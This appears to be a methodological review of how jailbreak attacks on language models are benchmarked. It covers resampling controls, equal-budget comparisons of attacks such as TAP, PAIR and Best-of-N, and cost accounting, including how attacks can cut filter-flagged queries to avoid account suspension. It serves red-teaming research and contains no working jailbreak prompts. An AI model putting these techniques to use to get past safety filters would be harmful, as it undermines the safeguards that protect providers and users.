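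The remaining 5 points are a poor estimate of the attack's search gain. The two rates come from different judges, as Chouldechova and colleagues note. The control also ran at an unusually high temperature, whereas a strict resampling control uses the attack's own sampling settings. And many of the 160 requests are hardly harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten in the category of political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate the relevant policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not in two. Requests that a model has little reason to refuse push both success rates towards 100%, which shrinks any difference between them. The experiment does establish that a single try was the wrong baseline for attacks that are allowed 50 tries.

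### One hundred answers to each unchanged request

Nguyen and colleagues ran their control on 50 requests from AdvBench, another public collection of harmful requests. Llama 2 7B answered each unchanged request 100 times at temperature 0.8. Three automatic judges scored the answers, and one of the researchers also read them.

| Judge | One answer per request | At least one of 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
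| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with a written rubric | 0% | 50% |
| Informal reading | – | about 42% |

Keyword matching accepts any answer that contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. The 100% means only that every request got at least one such answer, and some of those answers were incoherent text containing words from the request. The rubric comes from StrongREJECT, a published scoring method. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer gets marks from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The two marks are rescaled to a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as success. The informal reading, one person's subjective judgement, agreed closely with the rubric on the answers the rubric had accepted.

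Chouldechova and colleagues used the same classifier, released with Generation Exploitation, for their 83%. Here it gave 80% where the rubric gave 50%, so that figure might be much lower under a stricter judge, though nobody has rescored those answers.

A small chance of success per try can produce a jump from 0% to 50%. If all requests were equally hard, a success rate of 0.7% per try would be enough to reach 50% in 100 tries, and a single pass over 50 requests would show no successes about 70% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. They present this as a hypothesis, since some of the extra successes could be incoherent answers that the judge wrongly counted as successes.

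They did not report how often the control succeeded within their attacks' budgets. But if tries are independent, a 50% success rate in 100 tries implies, by Jensen's inequality, a rate of at least 1−0.5^(25/100), or 16%, in 25 tries. The rewriting attack scored 0% on the same model, Llama 2, with up to 25 answers and the same rubric, although any successes before its final revisions did not count. An attacker would apparently still have done better on this model by asking the plain question 25 times.

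### Why the reversed ranking settles little

Nguyen and colleagues increased the template attack's tries on Vicuna-7B from one to five. Its success rate rose from 32% to 66%, overtaking the rewriting attack. This rise is a repetition effect, because they changed only the number of tries. Its size is plausible, since five independent tries at a first-try rate of 32% could reach at most 85%.

Losing four restarts would by itself produce roughly the drop seen in the rewriting attack's success rate, from 64% to 16%. If one chain of five revisions succeeds 16% of the time, five independent chains could succeed up to 58% of the time, and the measured 64% is within sampling error of that. But these figures don't show whether a longer chain would have made up for the missing restarts. Two more runs would separate the effects: a single chain of 25 revisions, and five starting points with one response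 each.

A resampling control is also missing, so it is unknown whether either attack beats simply repeating the request. In the main benchmark, Vicuna gave a successful answer to 24% of the unchanged requests on a single try. A control with five tries could therefore score anywhere from 24% to 75%, and both attacks scored below 75% with five responses (66% and 16%). The single-chain rewriting attack succeeded on 8 of 50 requests, compared with 12 of 50 for one try at the unchanged request. That difference may be chance, but it hardly suggests that the search helps.

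### Random variation without feedback

Hughes and colleagues introduced Best-of-N, an attack that sends random variations of a request without using earlier answers to choose them. It can therefore also serve as a control for attacks that do use feedback, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend it as a tougher baseline than plain repetition.

Hughes and colleagues ran up to 10,000 tries at temperature 1 on each of 159 HarmBench requests and checked by hand every answer that the automatic judge flagged. At 10,000 tries, Best-of-N succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single try with the unchanged request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the attack would appear to gain 77 points if compared with one try.

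For a fairer comparison, they repeated the unchanged requests 500 times. They report Best-of-N's success rate at 500 tries and how many times higher it was than the control's, so readers can calculate the control's rate.

| Target | Best-of-N, 500 tries | Multiple of the control | Implied rate of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | 3.5 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 22 | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 3.5 | 19% |

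The paper has probably swapped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since GPT-4o had the higher success rate at both 100 and 10,000 tries. Either way, plain repetition explains a minor part of the success on all three targets, and random variation adds between 17 and about 50 points.

These results show a weakness in the resampling control, because an attack can beat plain repetition by a wide margin merely by changing the request. On the target where repetition scored 3%, Best-of-N scored 56% without using any answer to choose its next request. If an iterative attack scored 60% with 500 tries on that target, its search gain over the resampling control would be 57 points, but most of that gain could be had without feedback.

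Best-of-N is an imperfect version of the control with varied requests because it changes the request at random. An iterative attack usually has a helper model write its requests, and these may work better or worse than random changes. The cleanest control for feedback uses the same helper with the same instructions but withholds the target's answers and the judge's verdicts.

Best-of-N first became known for how its success rate scales with the number of tries. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve −log(ASR) = a × N^(−b), where ASR is the attack success rate after N tries. From the first 1,000 tries on text requests, they predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions were mostly too low where the final rate was high. Schaeffer and colleagues later explained this power law, and Biroli disputes it.

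### A search that beat a thousand repeats

Repeating a request can fall well short of searching for a better one. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench requests in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Unchanged requests succeeded on 46% with 50 tries each and on 65% with 1,000. A version of GCG that first optimised the request and then drew 50 answers succeeded on 84%. Searching therefore gained 38 percentage points at equal numbers of answers, and 19 points even when the unchanged requests had twenty times as many.

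GCG is not a black-box attack, so the result doesn't carry over directly. The search also used far more computation than the control. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one GCG step takes as much computation as generating 92 answers. At that rate, the computation for the 250 steps in this run could have given the control about 23,000 more tries, and nobody knows how it would have scored with those. But an attacker whose account might be suspended after a few hundred refusals cares about the number of answers, and by that measure the search clearly won.

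Beyer and colleagues also saved the request from every step of several attacks' searches, drew 50 answers to each request, and checked whether later requests succeeded more often than the first. Only GCG improved consistently, and PAIR improved to a lesser extent. The other attacks' final requests were mostly about as effective as their first. For one of these attacks, a hand-written starting template already worked so well on two of the models that it left little room for improvement. Before the test, they had suspected that attacks such as PAIR succeed mainly because every step draws another answer, and the results largely support this.

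A useful variant of the resampling control repeats the attack's first version instead of the bare request. Many attacks begin by placing the request inside an elaborate template, so comparing them with repeats of the bare request measures the combined effect of the template and the search. Comparing them with repeats of the first version measures only what the search adds to the template.

### Temperature and borderline requests

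Repeating an unchanged request at temperature 0 produces little variation in the answers. Hughes and colleagues repeated the unchanged requests 500 times at that setting and saw minimal improvement. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests five times each to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and had another model label every answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, between 5% and 12% of requests got more than one label at temperature 0, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0. Larsen attributes the variation at temperature 0 to small differences in floating-point arithmetic and to inconsistency in the labeling model.

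A search gain measured at temperature 0 is therefore almost the same as the gain over a single try, and it looks large for any attack that changes its requests. Best-of-N still worked at temperature 0, though it scored 0.7 to 27.7 points lower on text requests than at temperature 1, because its random changes to the request replaced the missing randomness in the answers. At temperature 0, a control is informative only if it varies its requests.

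Very high temperatures cause the opposite problem by making the answers incoherent. When Beyer and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to each unchanged request from Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate peaked near temperature 1.0 and then dropped sharply as the text became incoherent. Chouldechova and colleagues got their 83% success rate at temperature 2.0. The two studies used different models and different judges. Beyer and colleagues used the StrongREJECT judge, while Chouldechova and colleagues used the classifier that gave a success rate 30 points higher than a rubric did in the control by Nguyen and colleagues. Some of the successes at temperature 2.0 may therefore be nonsense that the classifier accepted, especially since each additional try gives a judge another chance to make a mistake.

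The success of repetition also depends on the mix of requests. Larsen found that answers to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least consistent. In 89% of these requests, fewer than 16 of 20 answers shared the most common label, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none about self-harm. Repetition alone can therefore succeed often on a test set with many borderline requests. Hughes and colleagues left out copyright requests, which may be one reason their control scored so low.

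All of these controls used models that newer ones have overtaken. Llama 2 dates from 2023, Beyer and colleagues tested only open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Hughes and colleagues attacked the leading commercial models of 2024. A newer model might refuse so consistently that repeating a request 100 times achieves nothing. The resampling control would then score close to zero, and nearly all of an attack's success rate would count as search gain. Evidence on somewhat newer targets comes mostly from Best-of-N, which He and colleagues found did better than six of seven attacks that use a helper model when each method had 100 target calls.

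### How to run the control

Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting a resampling control as well as a single try at each unchanged request.

1. Fix the requests, the model version, the system instructions, the temperature and the maximum answer length, and use them for both attack and control. If a real attacker could choose the temperature, add a second control at the temperature where repetition works best, and report it separately.
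2. Include warm-up calls in the control's budget. An attack that spends 1,000 calls warming up and then up to 20 on each of 50 requests has used as many as 40 per request, so the control gets 40 tries.
3. Send each unchanged request that many times, each time in a new conversation. If the attack starts from a template, do the same with its first version.
4. Keep going after a success, and save every answer, including refusals and errors. Hughes and colleagues stopped each request once the automatic judge accepted an answer. When a person later rejected that answer, the request's remaining tries had never taken place, and on some models the success curve levelled off too early as a result.
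5. Score the answers with the attack's final judge, following the same rules for choosing which answers to score. If people check the attack's successes by hand, they should check the control's as well, preferably without knowing which is which.
6. Plot the control's success rate beside the attack's at every budget, and publish the outcome for each request.
7. Repeat the exercise with varied requests whose author, whether a program or a helper model, never sees an answer.

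Researchers usually have to repeat the request without searching at the time they run the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues tried to reanalyse existing logs but found them too coarse, so they ran their own experiments. Cost is rarely a good reason to skip this step. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of Best-of-N with 100 tries on GPT-4o at $9.

### When no control is needed

Much red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, does not need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that serves as an "existence proof", meaning it aims only to show that a model can behave badly. One harmful answer that a competent person has checked is enough to show this, however many attempts it took. Requiring a matched control would only delay the report of a real flaw.

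The exemption no longer applies when someone uses the example to explain the flaw or to rank the method that found it. Suppose a tester gets a harmful answer on the fortieth reworded request, and the developer then trains the model to refuse that wording. If the original request would also have succeeded within forty tries, the flaw is still there, and sending the original request forty times could have revealed that.

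## Experiments that give every attack the same budget

A resampling control compares one attack with plain repetition. To learn which of several attacks searches best, researchers also need to run them all on the same requests, with the same judge and the same number of target calls. When Nguyen and colleagues gave two attacks five responses each, the ranking reversed. He and colleagues tracked eight attacks and three sets of fixed templates call by call, up to 100 calls, which shows where such reversals happen and how large they are.

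### Eleven attacks with 100 calls per request

The template sets are hand-written, with five templates in one set and eight in each of the others. The remaining eight attacks are Best-of-N, the random-variation attack, and seven that use a helper model to write requests. These seven include PAIR and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which extends PAIR. At each step, TAP writes several revisions of every request it has kept, drops any that are off topic, sends the rest, and keeps the highest-scoring ones for the next step.

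Each attack could make up to 100 calls to the target model for each of 200 HarmBench requests, stopping at its first success. The targets were two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. All seven helper-based attacks used the same small helper, Qwen2.5-7B, so none had the advantage of a stronger helper. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers. He et al. then repeated the comparison on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, another public collection, and ran both sets again with a different helper.

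Counting warm-up responses as target calls matters most for AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that begins with four rounds of exploration. If these responses weren't counted, an attack could do any amount of its search during warm-up and then appear to succeed almost at once.

The attacks' average success rates across the five targets ranged from 24% to 99% within 100 calls. Best-of-N reached 81%, compared with 70% for TAP and 61% for PAIR. One set of eight templates reached 91% with at most eight calls, but its writers had done their searching beforehand, and He and colleagues acknowledge that counting target calls leaves out this work. The same templates did much worse in a later test with a different judge, scoring 33% on GPT-5 and 11% on both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

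### Where two curves cross

On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP starts well ahead of Best-of-N but finishes slightly behind. The intervals below use the usual formula for the difference between two independent success rates.

| Budget | TAP | Best-of-N | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 calls | 60.5% | 43.5% | TAP ahead by 17 points | 7 to 27 |
| 100 calls | 91.5% | 96.0% | Best-of-N ahead by 4.5 points | −0.2 to 9.2 |

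The gap is clear at five calls and borderline at 100. Both attacks were tested on the same requests, so the strength of the evidence also depends on how many requests they both failed on. At 100 calls, TAP failed on 17 requests and Best-of-N on 8. If those 8 are among the 17, the attacks differ on nine requests and Best-of-N succeeded on all nine. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.4% of the time. If the attacks never failed on the same request, the split is 17 to 8, and chance would produce one at least that uneven 11% of the time. At five calls, even the least favourable overlap gives a result that chance would produce less than 2% of the time.

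Best-of-N also leads on JailbreakBench, with 95% against 90% for TAP on this target. Pooling all 300 requests gives a gap of 4.7 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 8.6, so Best-of-N probably overtakes TAP here by a small margin.

He and colleagues estimated their uncertainty with a bootstrap. For two of the targets, they drew 200 requests at random from the 200 they had tested, allowing repeats, and recomputed every curve. They did this 2,000 times. The general shape of the curves held up, but some intervals overlapped at particular budgets, and they warn against treating small differences there as a ranking, which agrees with the calculation above. They also point out that redrawing the requests doesn't measure how the results would change with a fresh run of the attacks or a different judge.

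Their tables list Best-of-N twice for the same 200 requests, once beside each helper model, although Best-of-N uses no helper. The two rates differ by 0.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 6.5 points on the smaller gpt-oss model. If these are separate runs, randomness between runs can by itself change a result by more than the late gap between TAP and Best-of-N.

TAP's early lead is real, but feedback probably explains little of it. In this experiment TAP started from three roots and wrote three requests from each. If the program follows the published algorithm, it sends those nine requests before revising any. Unless it drops more than four of them as off topic, its first five calls don't use earlier answers. The lead would then come from the helper's wording, which works better than random changes on this target.

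### The same search on different targets

The average over five targets hides large differences between them. He and colleagues also ran TAP and Best-of-N as baselines in a 20-call test on newer models, using JailbreakBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge.

| Test | Target | TAP | Best-of-N | TAP minus Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, 100 calls | Llama 3.1 8B | 91.5% | 96.0% | −4.5 |
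| | Llama 3.1 70B | 94.5% | 93.0% | +1.5 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 58.0% | 92.0% | −34.0 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 22.5% | 71.0% | −48.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 85.0% | 54.5% | +30.5 |
| JailbreakBench, 20 calls | gpt-oss-20b | 60% | 33% | +27 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 31% | 36% | −5 |
| | GPT-5 | 50% | 7% | +43 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 2% | +10 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 12% | +31 |

Success rates from the two tests do not belong on one curve. On gpt-oss-20b, TAP succeeded on 60% of the JailbreakBench requests with 20 calls, but on only 56% of the same requests with 100 calls and Llama Guard 4 as the judge. Success cannot fall as the budget grows within one run under one judge, so the drop must come from the change of judge or from chance differences between runs.

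In each test, the last column gives the search gain over Best-of-N, the control without feedback. At 20 calls, the gain on GPT-5 has a 95% interval of 32 to 54 points, while the loss on gpt-oss-120b is within sampling error. At 100 calls, the same search gains 30 points on GPT-4o and loses 49 on gpt-oss-120b. The search gain on one model is therefore a poor guide to the gain on another. He et al. suggest that AutoDAN-Turbo does poorly on the gpt-oss models because they refuse in very uniform language, so a refusal may contain little information that a search can use. The same explanation might apply to TAP.

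The gains on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combine two advantages, since TAP has both a helper that writes fluent requests and access to the target's answers. Averaged over the three commercial models in the 20-call test, TAP reached 20.3% at ten calls and 35.0% at twenty. If calls 11 to 20 had been an independent repeat of the first ten, the rate could have reached at most 1−(1−0.203)², or 36.5%. The measured rate is just below that ceiling, so repetition alone could explain the increase, though feedback may have helped. Best-of-N was also at a disadvantage because every target ran at temperature 0, where Hughes and colleagues had found it weaker.

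*Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) makes a later equal-budget comparison that includes Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic's current range. With 40 calls, its new attack succeeded on 31% of requests and TAP on 25%, a gap that would be within sampling error even with 200 requests. The new attack succeeded on 14% with 5 calls, so the larger budget more than doubled its success rate. Extra calls made little difference across five open models, where the new attack averaged 84.4% with 10 calls and 86.8% with 40.

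### Averages that leave out failures

He and colleagues report the average number of target calls as well as the success rate. A request that first succeeds at call b counts as b calls, and one that never succeeds counts as the full budget B.

This average follows directly from the success curve. A request uses its next call only if all its earlier calls have failed, so the average equals

(1 − ASR@0) + (1 − ASR@1) + … + (1 − ASR@(B−1)),

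where ASR@0 is zero. For the invented log of five requests, this gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.8, the same average as counting the calls directly. Geometrically, the average is the area above the curve, so it rewards early success. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP averages 16.2 calls and Best-of-N 27.4, although Best-of-N succeeds on more requests by the end. Anyone who sees only the averages would miss the crossing.

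The definition also provides a check on published figures. If an attack fails on 97% of requests with a budget of 100 calls, the failures alone add 97 calls to the average. But one table from He and colleagues gives an attack called GPTFuzzer a success rate of 3% and an average of 61.4 calls. At least five entries in the tables for the second helper model are too low in this way. Some searches may have ended early and been counted at the number of calls they actually made instead of the full budget.

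Researchers often average the number of queries over successful attacks only, which can make a hard target look easy. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced PAIR, allowed up to 90 target calls per request and reported 13.7 "queries per success" on Claude Instant 1.2, compared with 23.7 on GPT-4. But PAIR succeeded on 3% of requests on Claude Instant 1.2 and 48% on GPT-4. Counting each failure as 90 calls raises the averages to about 88 and 58, which makes Claude Instant 1.2 look like the harder target.

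Other papers count different calls as queries. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports 7.9 queries per success for its own attack, 26.4 for TAP and 35.3 for PAIR. These figures include target and helper calls but not judge calls, and again cover only successes. PAIR makes about one helper call for each target call, so its 35.3 queries would correspond to roughly 18 target calls.

Attacks that send similar numbers of queries on average may also have different query limits. *Tree of Attacks* (2023) chose TAP's settings so that it and PAIR would send comparable numbers of queries, and on most targets TAP succeeded more often with fewer queries. On Claude 3 Opus, however, TAP succeeded 60% of the time with an average of 116.2 queries, while PAIR succeeded 24% of the time with an average of 55.0. With four revisions per request, ten requests kept at each step and ten steps, TAP could send up to 4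 + 16 + 8×40 = 340 queries. PAIR's limit was apparently 60, since it averaged exactly 60.0 on Llama 2, where it never succeeded. Stopping both attacks at 60 queries would have given a fairer comparison.

### Reading a small budget off a long run

He and colleagues ran each attack once with a limit of 100 calls and took the results for smaller budgets from the same run. For example, the result for five calls is what the attack had achieved by its fifth call. *TempQ-Jail* (2026), which compares attacks on text-to-video generators, does the same and does not reselect or reorder the requests for each budget.

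This is efficient, and it fits an attacker who doesn't know when access will end, for example because the provider may close the account. In optimisation research, a method suited to that situation is called an *anytime algorithm*, meaning that it can stop at any budget and return the best solution it has found. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) notes that people who compare algorithms often don't yet know the budget they will have in practice, which is a good reason to look at the whole curve.

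An attacker who knows that only five calls are available would set up the search differently. TAP could write two requests, read the answers, and use the other three calls for revisions, whereas the version tested here probably writes nine requests before revising any. Its score at five calls therefore measures the start of a 100-call search, and may well understate what TAP could do if it were set up for five.

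Comparing optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a language model's parameters during training, is a close parallel. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) re-tested optimisers and found that the ranking of two could flip between the middle and the end of a run, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, falls on a schedule made for the run's planned length. They also found that many claimed gains came from poorly tuned baselines. Inventors of new optimisers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, but tuning the learning rate alone could make the standard optimiser up to twice as fast on a small model. Compared with a well-tuned baseline, the new optimisers were at most 1.4 times as fast, and only 1.1 times as fast for the largest models tested.

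Some baselines in the comparison by He and colleagues may have had the same problem. PAIR's designers recommend 30 streams of three revisions each, and report that performance drops in streams longer than 50 revisions because the helper gets stuck repeating itself. He and colleagues list a maximum of 100 iterations for PAIR and mention no separate streams. If they ran it as one long stream, they used the arrangement its designers advise against, and PAIR's 61% may reflect that arrangement more than the method. Another attack, AutoDAN, ran for eight rounds with ten candidates, which is too few to use 100 calls unless it sends some candidates more than once.

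The first-call results are also odd. On JailbreakBench, TAP averaged 16.4% on its first call and PAIR 0.8%. PAIR is a special case of TAP without the extra revisions and the pruning, so the two should do about equally well on that call, apart from the effect of removing off-topic requests. The gap probably reflects differences in how the programs begin, since He and colleagues adapted them from different code collections. Rainbow Teaming, another helper-based attack, succeeded on none of the 200 HarmBench requests on gpt-oss-120b but on 47% of the JailbreakBench requests, which suggests a fault in one of the runs.

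The choice of helper model also affects the ranking. When Mistral-7B replaced Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN's average on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. On JailbreakBench, the same change raised PAIR's score by 8 points and lowered Rainbow Teaming's by 11.

He and his colleagues are also promoting their own attack, which has the highest average in the 20-call test. They had a reason to choose a budget, judge and baseline settings that favor it, and could have done so unintentionally. The comparison between TAP and Best-of-N is less likely to be biased in this way, because they had no obvious interest in which baseline did better. But they may still have configured TAP poorly, which would make search look less useful than it is.

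Hansen, Tušar and colleagues (2016) set out rules for this in *COCO*, a guide to benchmarking optimisation algorithms on the platform of the same name. They ask researchers to report how many settings they tried and roughly how much budget the tuning used. They encourage benchmarking different settings as if they were different algorithms, and they consider algorithms comparable only up to the smallest budget that any of them received. For attacks, this would mean drawing separate curves for versions of TAP tuned for 5 and 100 calls, and tuning both on requests that are not in the final test.

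A researcher can tune the arrangement of a nested search without a new run for every budget. Suppose they run 30 independent chains of 12 revisions for each tuning request, which uses 360 target calls, and record the call at which each chain first succeeds. From this log they can estimate how often at least one of 12 chains would succeed on its first call, at least one of 4 chains within three calls, or a single chain within 12 calls. Each of these arrangements has a budget of 12 calls. The estimator for repeated independent tries applies if each chain counts as one try and keeps running until it succeeds or reaches its limit, even after another chain has succeeded.

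### The helper's work between target calls

Two attacks with the same target budget can do very different amounts of work before each call to the target. He and colleagues therefore also used their curves to compare attacks at a fixed success rate. They found the smallest target budget at which each helper-based attack reached that rate and recorded the average number of attacker calls at that budget. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) calls this a fixed-target comparison. It is easier to interpret than a difference in success rates, because "ten times faster" means more to most people than a small difference in quality. However, the researcher has to decide how to treat runs that never reach the chosen level.

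These are the results on Llama 3.1 8B with the JailbreakBench requests.

| Attack | Target budget for 60% success | Attacker calls | Target budget for 90% success | Attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |

ReNeLLM looks very efficient if only target calls count, but it may generate several drafts with its helper model before it sends anything to the target. A separate filter model screens the drafts, and its calls appear in neither column. PAIR needs more target calls than ReNeLLM to reach 60% but fewer than half as many attacker calls, so the better choice depends on which kind of call is scarcer. At 90%, TAP needs more of both kinds of call than Rainbow Teaming and ReNeLLM, so it is a poor choice whichever kind is scarcer. Best-of-N, which He and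 colleagues left out of this analysis, reached 95% on the same requests within 100 target calls and with no attacker calls.

The number of attacker calls an attack needs varies with the setting. On Llama 3.1 70B, with the HarmBench requests and the Mistral helper, ReNeLLM reached 60% with one target call and 3.8 attacker calls. PAIR needed seven target calls and also used 3.8 attacker calls, so in that setting ReNeLLM saved target calls with almost no extra attacker calls.

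### Computation as the common unit

Since attacks spend different kinds of calls, some researchers convert everything into computation. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs. One pass of L tokens of text through a model with N parameters takes about 2×N×L FLOPs. They compared PAIR with a method that picks one of eight templates at random at every step, and their formulas for the cost of one step are

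template step = 2 × N(target) × L(answer) + 2 × N(judge) × L(judge's input),

PAIR step = template step + 2 × N(helper) × L(helper's text).

They use these compute figures to draw a risk-compute curve, with one point for each limit on the number of steps. The vertical axis shows the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded within that limit, and the horizontal axis shows the average computation used per request. A request that succeeds at the third step adds the computation of three steps. They summarise the curve by the computation needed to reach 50% success.

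Ehghaghi and colleagues ran both attacks with up to ten steps on 200 HarmBench requests and repeated every run with ten random seeds. The table shows the compute used, in teraFLOPs (TFLOPs), or trillions of FLOPs, for four of the nine models they tested with both methods.

| Target | PAIR, ten steps | Templates, ten steps | PAIR, TFLOPs to 50% | Templates, TFLOPs to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 94% | 38.9 | 22.8 |
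| Qwen3-4B | 98% | 86% | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 75% | 83% | 44.8 | 24.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 79% | 90% | 72.4 | 25.7 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate after ten steps is three points higher than the template method's, but PAIR needs 1.7 times as much computation to reach 50% success. The template method reached 50% with less computation on all nine models, including those where PAIR had the higher success rate after ten steps. Because the template method doesn't use the target's answers, it can also serve as a control with varied requests. PAIR's search gain over this control at ten steps ranges from plus 12 points on Qwen3-4B to minus 11 on Tulu 3, another sign of how much the gain depends on the target.

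The totals are hard to reconcile with the size of the judge, which has 8 billion parameters and, according to Ehghaghi and colleagues, an average input of about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. By their formula, judging a single answer should take at least 29 TFLOPs, yet the template method is reported to reach 50% on Qwen2.5-7B with a total of 22.8 TFLOPs. Either one of these figures is wrong or the totals leave out part of the judge's work. The judge's share matters because both attacks run the judge at every step. If judging takes up most of the computation, counting computation is nearly the same as counting steps, and the extra computation for PAIR's helper makes almost no difference. An attacker who reads the answers in person would not need any computation for judging.

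Researchers disagree about units because they disagree about what limits the attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues start from the security concept of a work factor, the effort needed to break a system. They argue that counting queries treats a template that takes little compute as equal to an optimisation step that takes much more. In the most extreme example, GCG needed about 400 TFLOPs to reach 50% on Qwen2.5-7B, more than 17 times as much as the templates, because each step evaluates 128 candidates. Researchers have described GCG's budget as one answer per request after 500 steps, as ten steps, and as 256,000 queries. FLOPs put all such descriptions on one scale and do not change with the hardware. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* also plots success against the attacker's computation, and finds that attacks that rewrite prompts are more efficient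 than optimisation-based ones.

He and colleagues object that nobody outside the provider can work out the FLOPs of a closed model, because its size is secret. They also argue that a single total combines resources an attacker cannot exchange for one another. An attacker whose account has reached its query limit cannot get more queries by adding computing power on their own machine. Two attacks with equal FLOPs may therefore carry very different risks of detection.

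Each side is right about a different attacker. Someone who attacks an open model on rented hardware pays for computation and can send as many requests as the hardware allows, so FLOPs are the natural unit. Someone who attacks a commercial service with a small helper model can usually generate more drafts more easily than they can make more target calls, so target calls are the natural unit. Target calls also suit the question of how well an attack searches, because each answer from the target gives the search a unit of information to use. But a count of calls alone would credit an attack with a good search when it has only used more computation between calls.

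Reporting both is easy if researchers publish the raw counts instead of a converted total. The useful counts are target calls, attacker calls, judge and filter calls made during the search, and tokens read and written by each model. Readers can then apply their own prices and, where they know the model sizes, estimate FLOPs. He and colleagues concede that their counts omit tokens and prices. Their protocol also does not yet cover attacks that spread one attempt over several conversation turns.

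### Calls that trigger a review

Even target calls differ in cost if some of them draw attention. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, studied this for attacks on image classifiers that filter out forbidden content. A query that the filter flags can lead to a slower connection or a closed account, while an unflagged query costs almost nothing. They write the total cost as

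cost = (all queries) × c₀ + (flagged queries) × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the small basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger additional cost of a flagged one.

In the attacks Debenedetti and colleagues examined, at least half of all queries were flagged. They modified several attacks to cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, usually by making more queries overall. In one modified attack, flagged queries fell by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 while unflagged queries rose at least 350-fold. That change is worthwhile only if a flagged query harms the attacker about a thousand times as much as an unflagged one. Because the actual harm varies between services, they recommend publishing both counts. They add that settings tuned to minimise all queries may be wrong once flagged queries are given more weight, so a fair comparison has to tune each attack for the chosen weight as well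 as for the budget.

Critics have questioned both sides of this trade. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that the few hundred flagged queries the modified attacks still need would be more than enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that some of these attacks send around a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which adds up to a large cost even if each unflagged query costs little. The conference version of that work, *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2026), instead minimises the combined cost of both kinds of query and reports lower totals than earlier methods at a range of cost ratios.

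For language models, He and colleagues ran three versions of their own attack on 100 requests against Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a limit of 20 target calls per request, and recorded how many calls the serving interface marked as filtered. One version succeeded on 57% of requests and had 15% of its 1,198 calls filtered. Another succeeded on 46% and had 40% of its 1,580 calls filtered. Under the same limit, the first version therefore had about 1.8 filtered calls per request and the second about 6.4. If a provider closed an account after 50 filtered calls, the first version would get through about 28 requests and the second about 8.

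The resampling control sends the harmful request in plain words every time, so a provider may flag nearly all of its calls, while an attack that rewrites its requests may attract fewer flags. With equal numbers of target calls, the control could therefore get an account suspended long before the attack does. Comparing the two at equal numbers of calls is still the right way to measure how much the search adds. To estimate what a real attacker could achieve, it helps to also plot both success rates against the number of flagged calls.

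## Ablations of attacks with an inner and an outer loop

Equal-budget comparisons can show that one attack beats another, but not which component is responsible. To find out, researchers usually run an ablation, in which they remove or replace one component, repeat the attack, and attribute the drop in success to that component. This attribution is easily wrong in a nested search, because each loop also multiplies the number of attempts.

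### Deleting a loop deletes tries

Suppose an attack uses five settings with five tries per setting (K = 5 and M = 5), so it makes at most 25 target calls per request. Suppose also that neither loop improves the attempts, so every call succeeds with probability 10% regardless of earlier calls. The full attack succeeds on 1−0.9^25, or 93%, of requests. Without the inner loop, it makes one call in each of five settings and succeeds on 1−0.9^5, or 41%. Without the outer loop, it makes five calls in one setting and also succeeds on 41%. In an ablation table, each loop would appear to contribute 52 percentage points. These contributions add up to 104 points, more than the attack's total success rate, and both are due entirely to the cap falling from 25 calls to 5.

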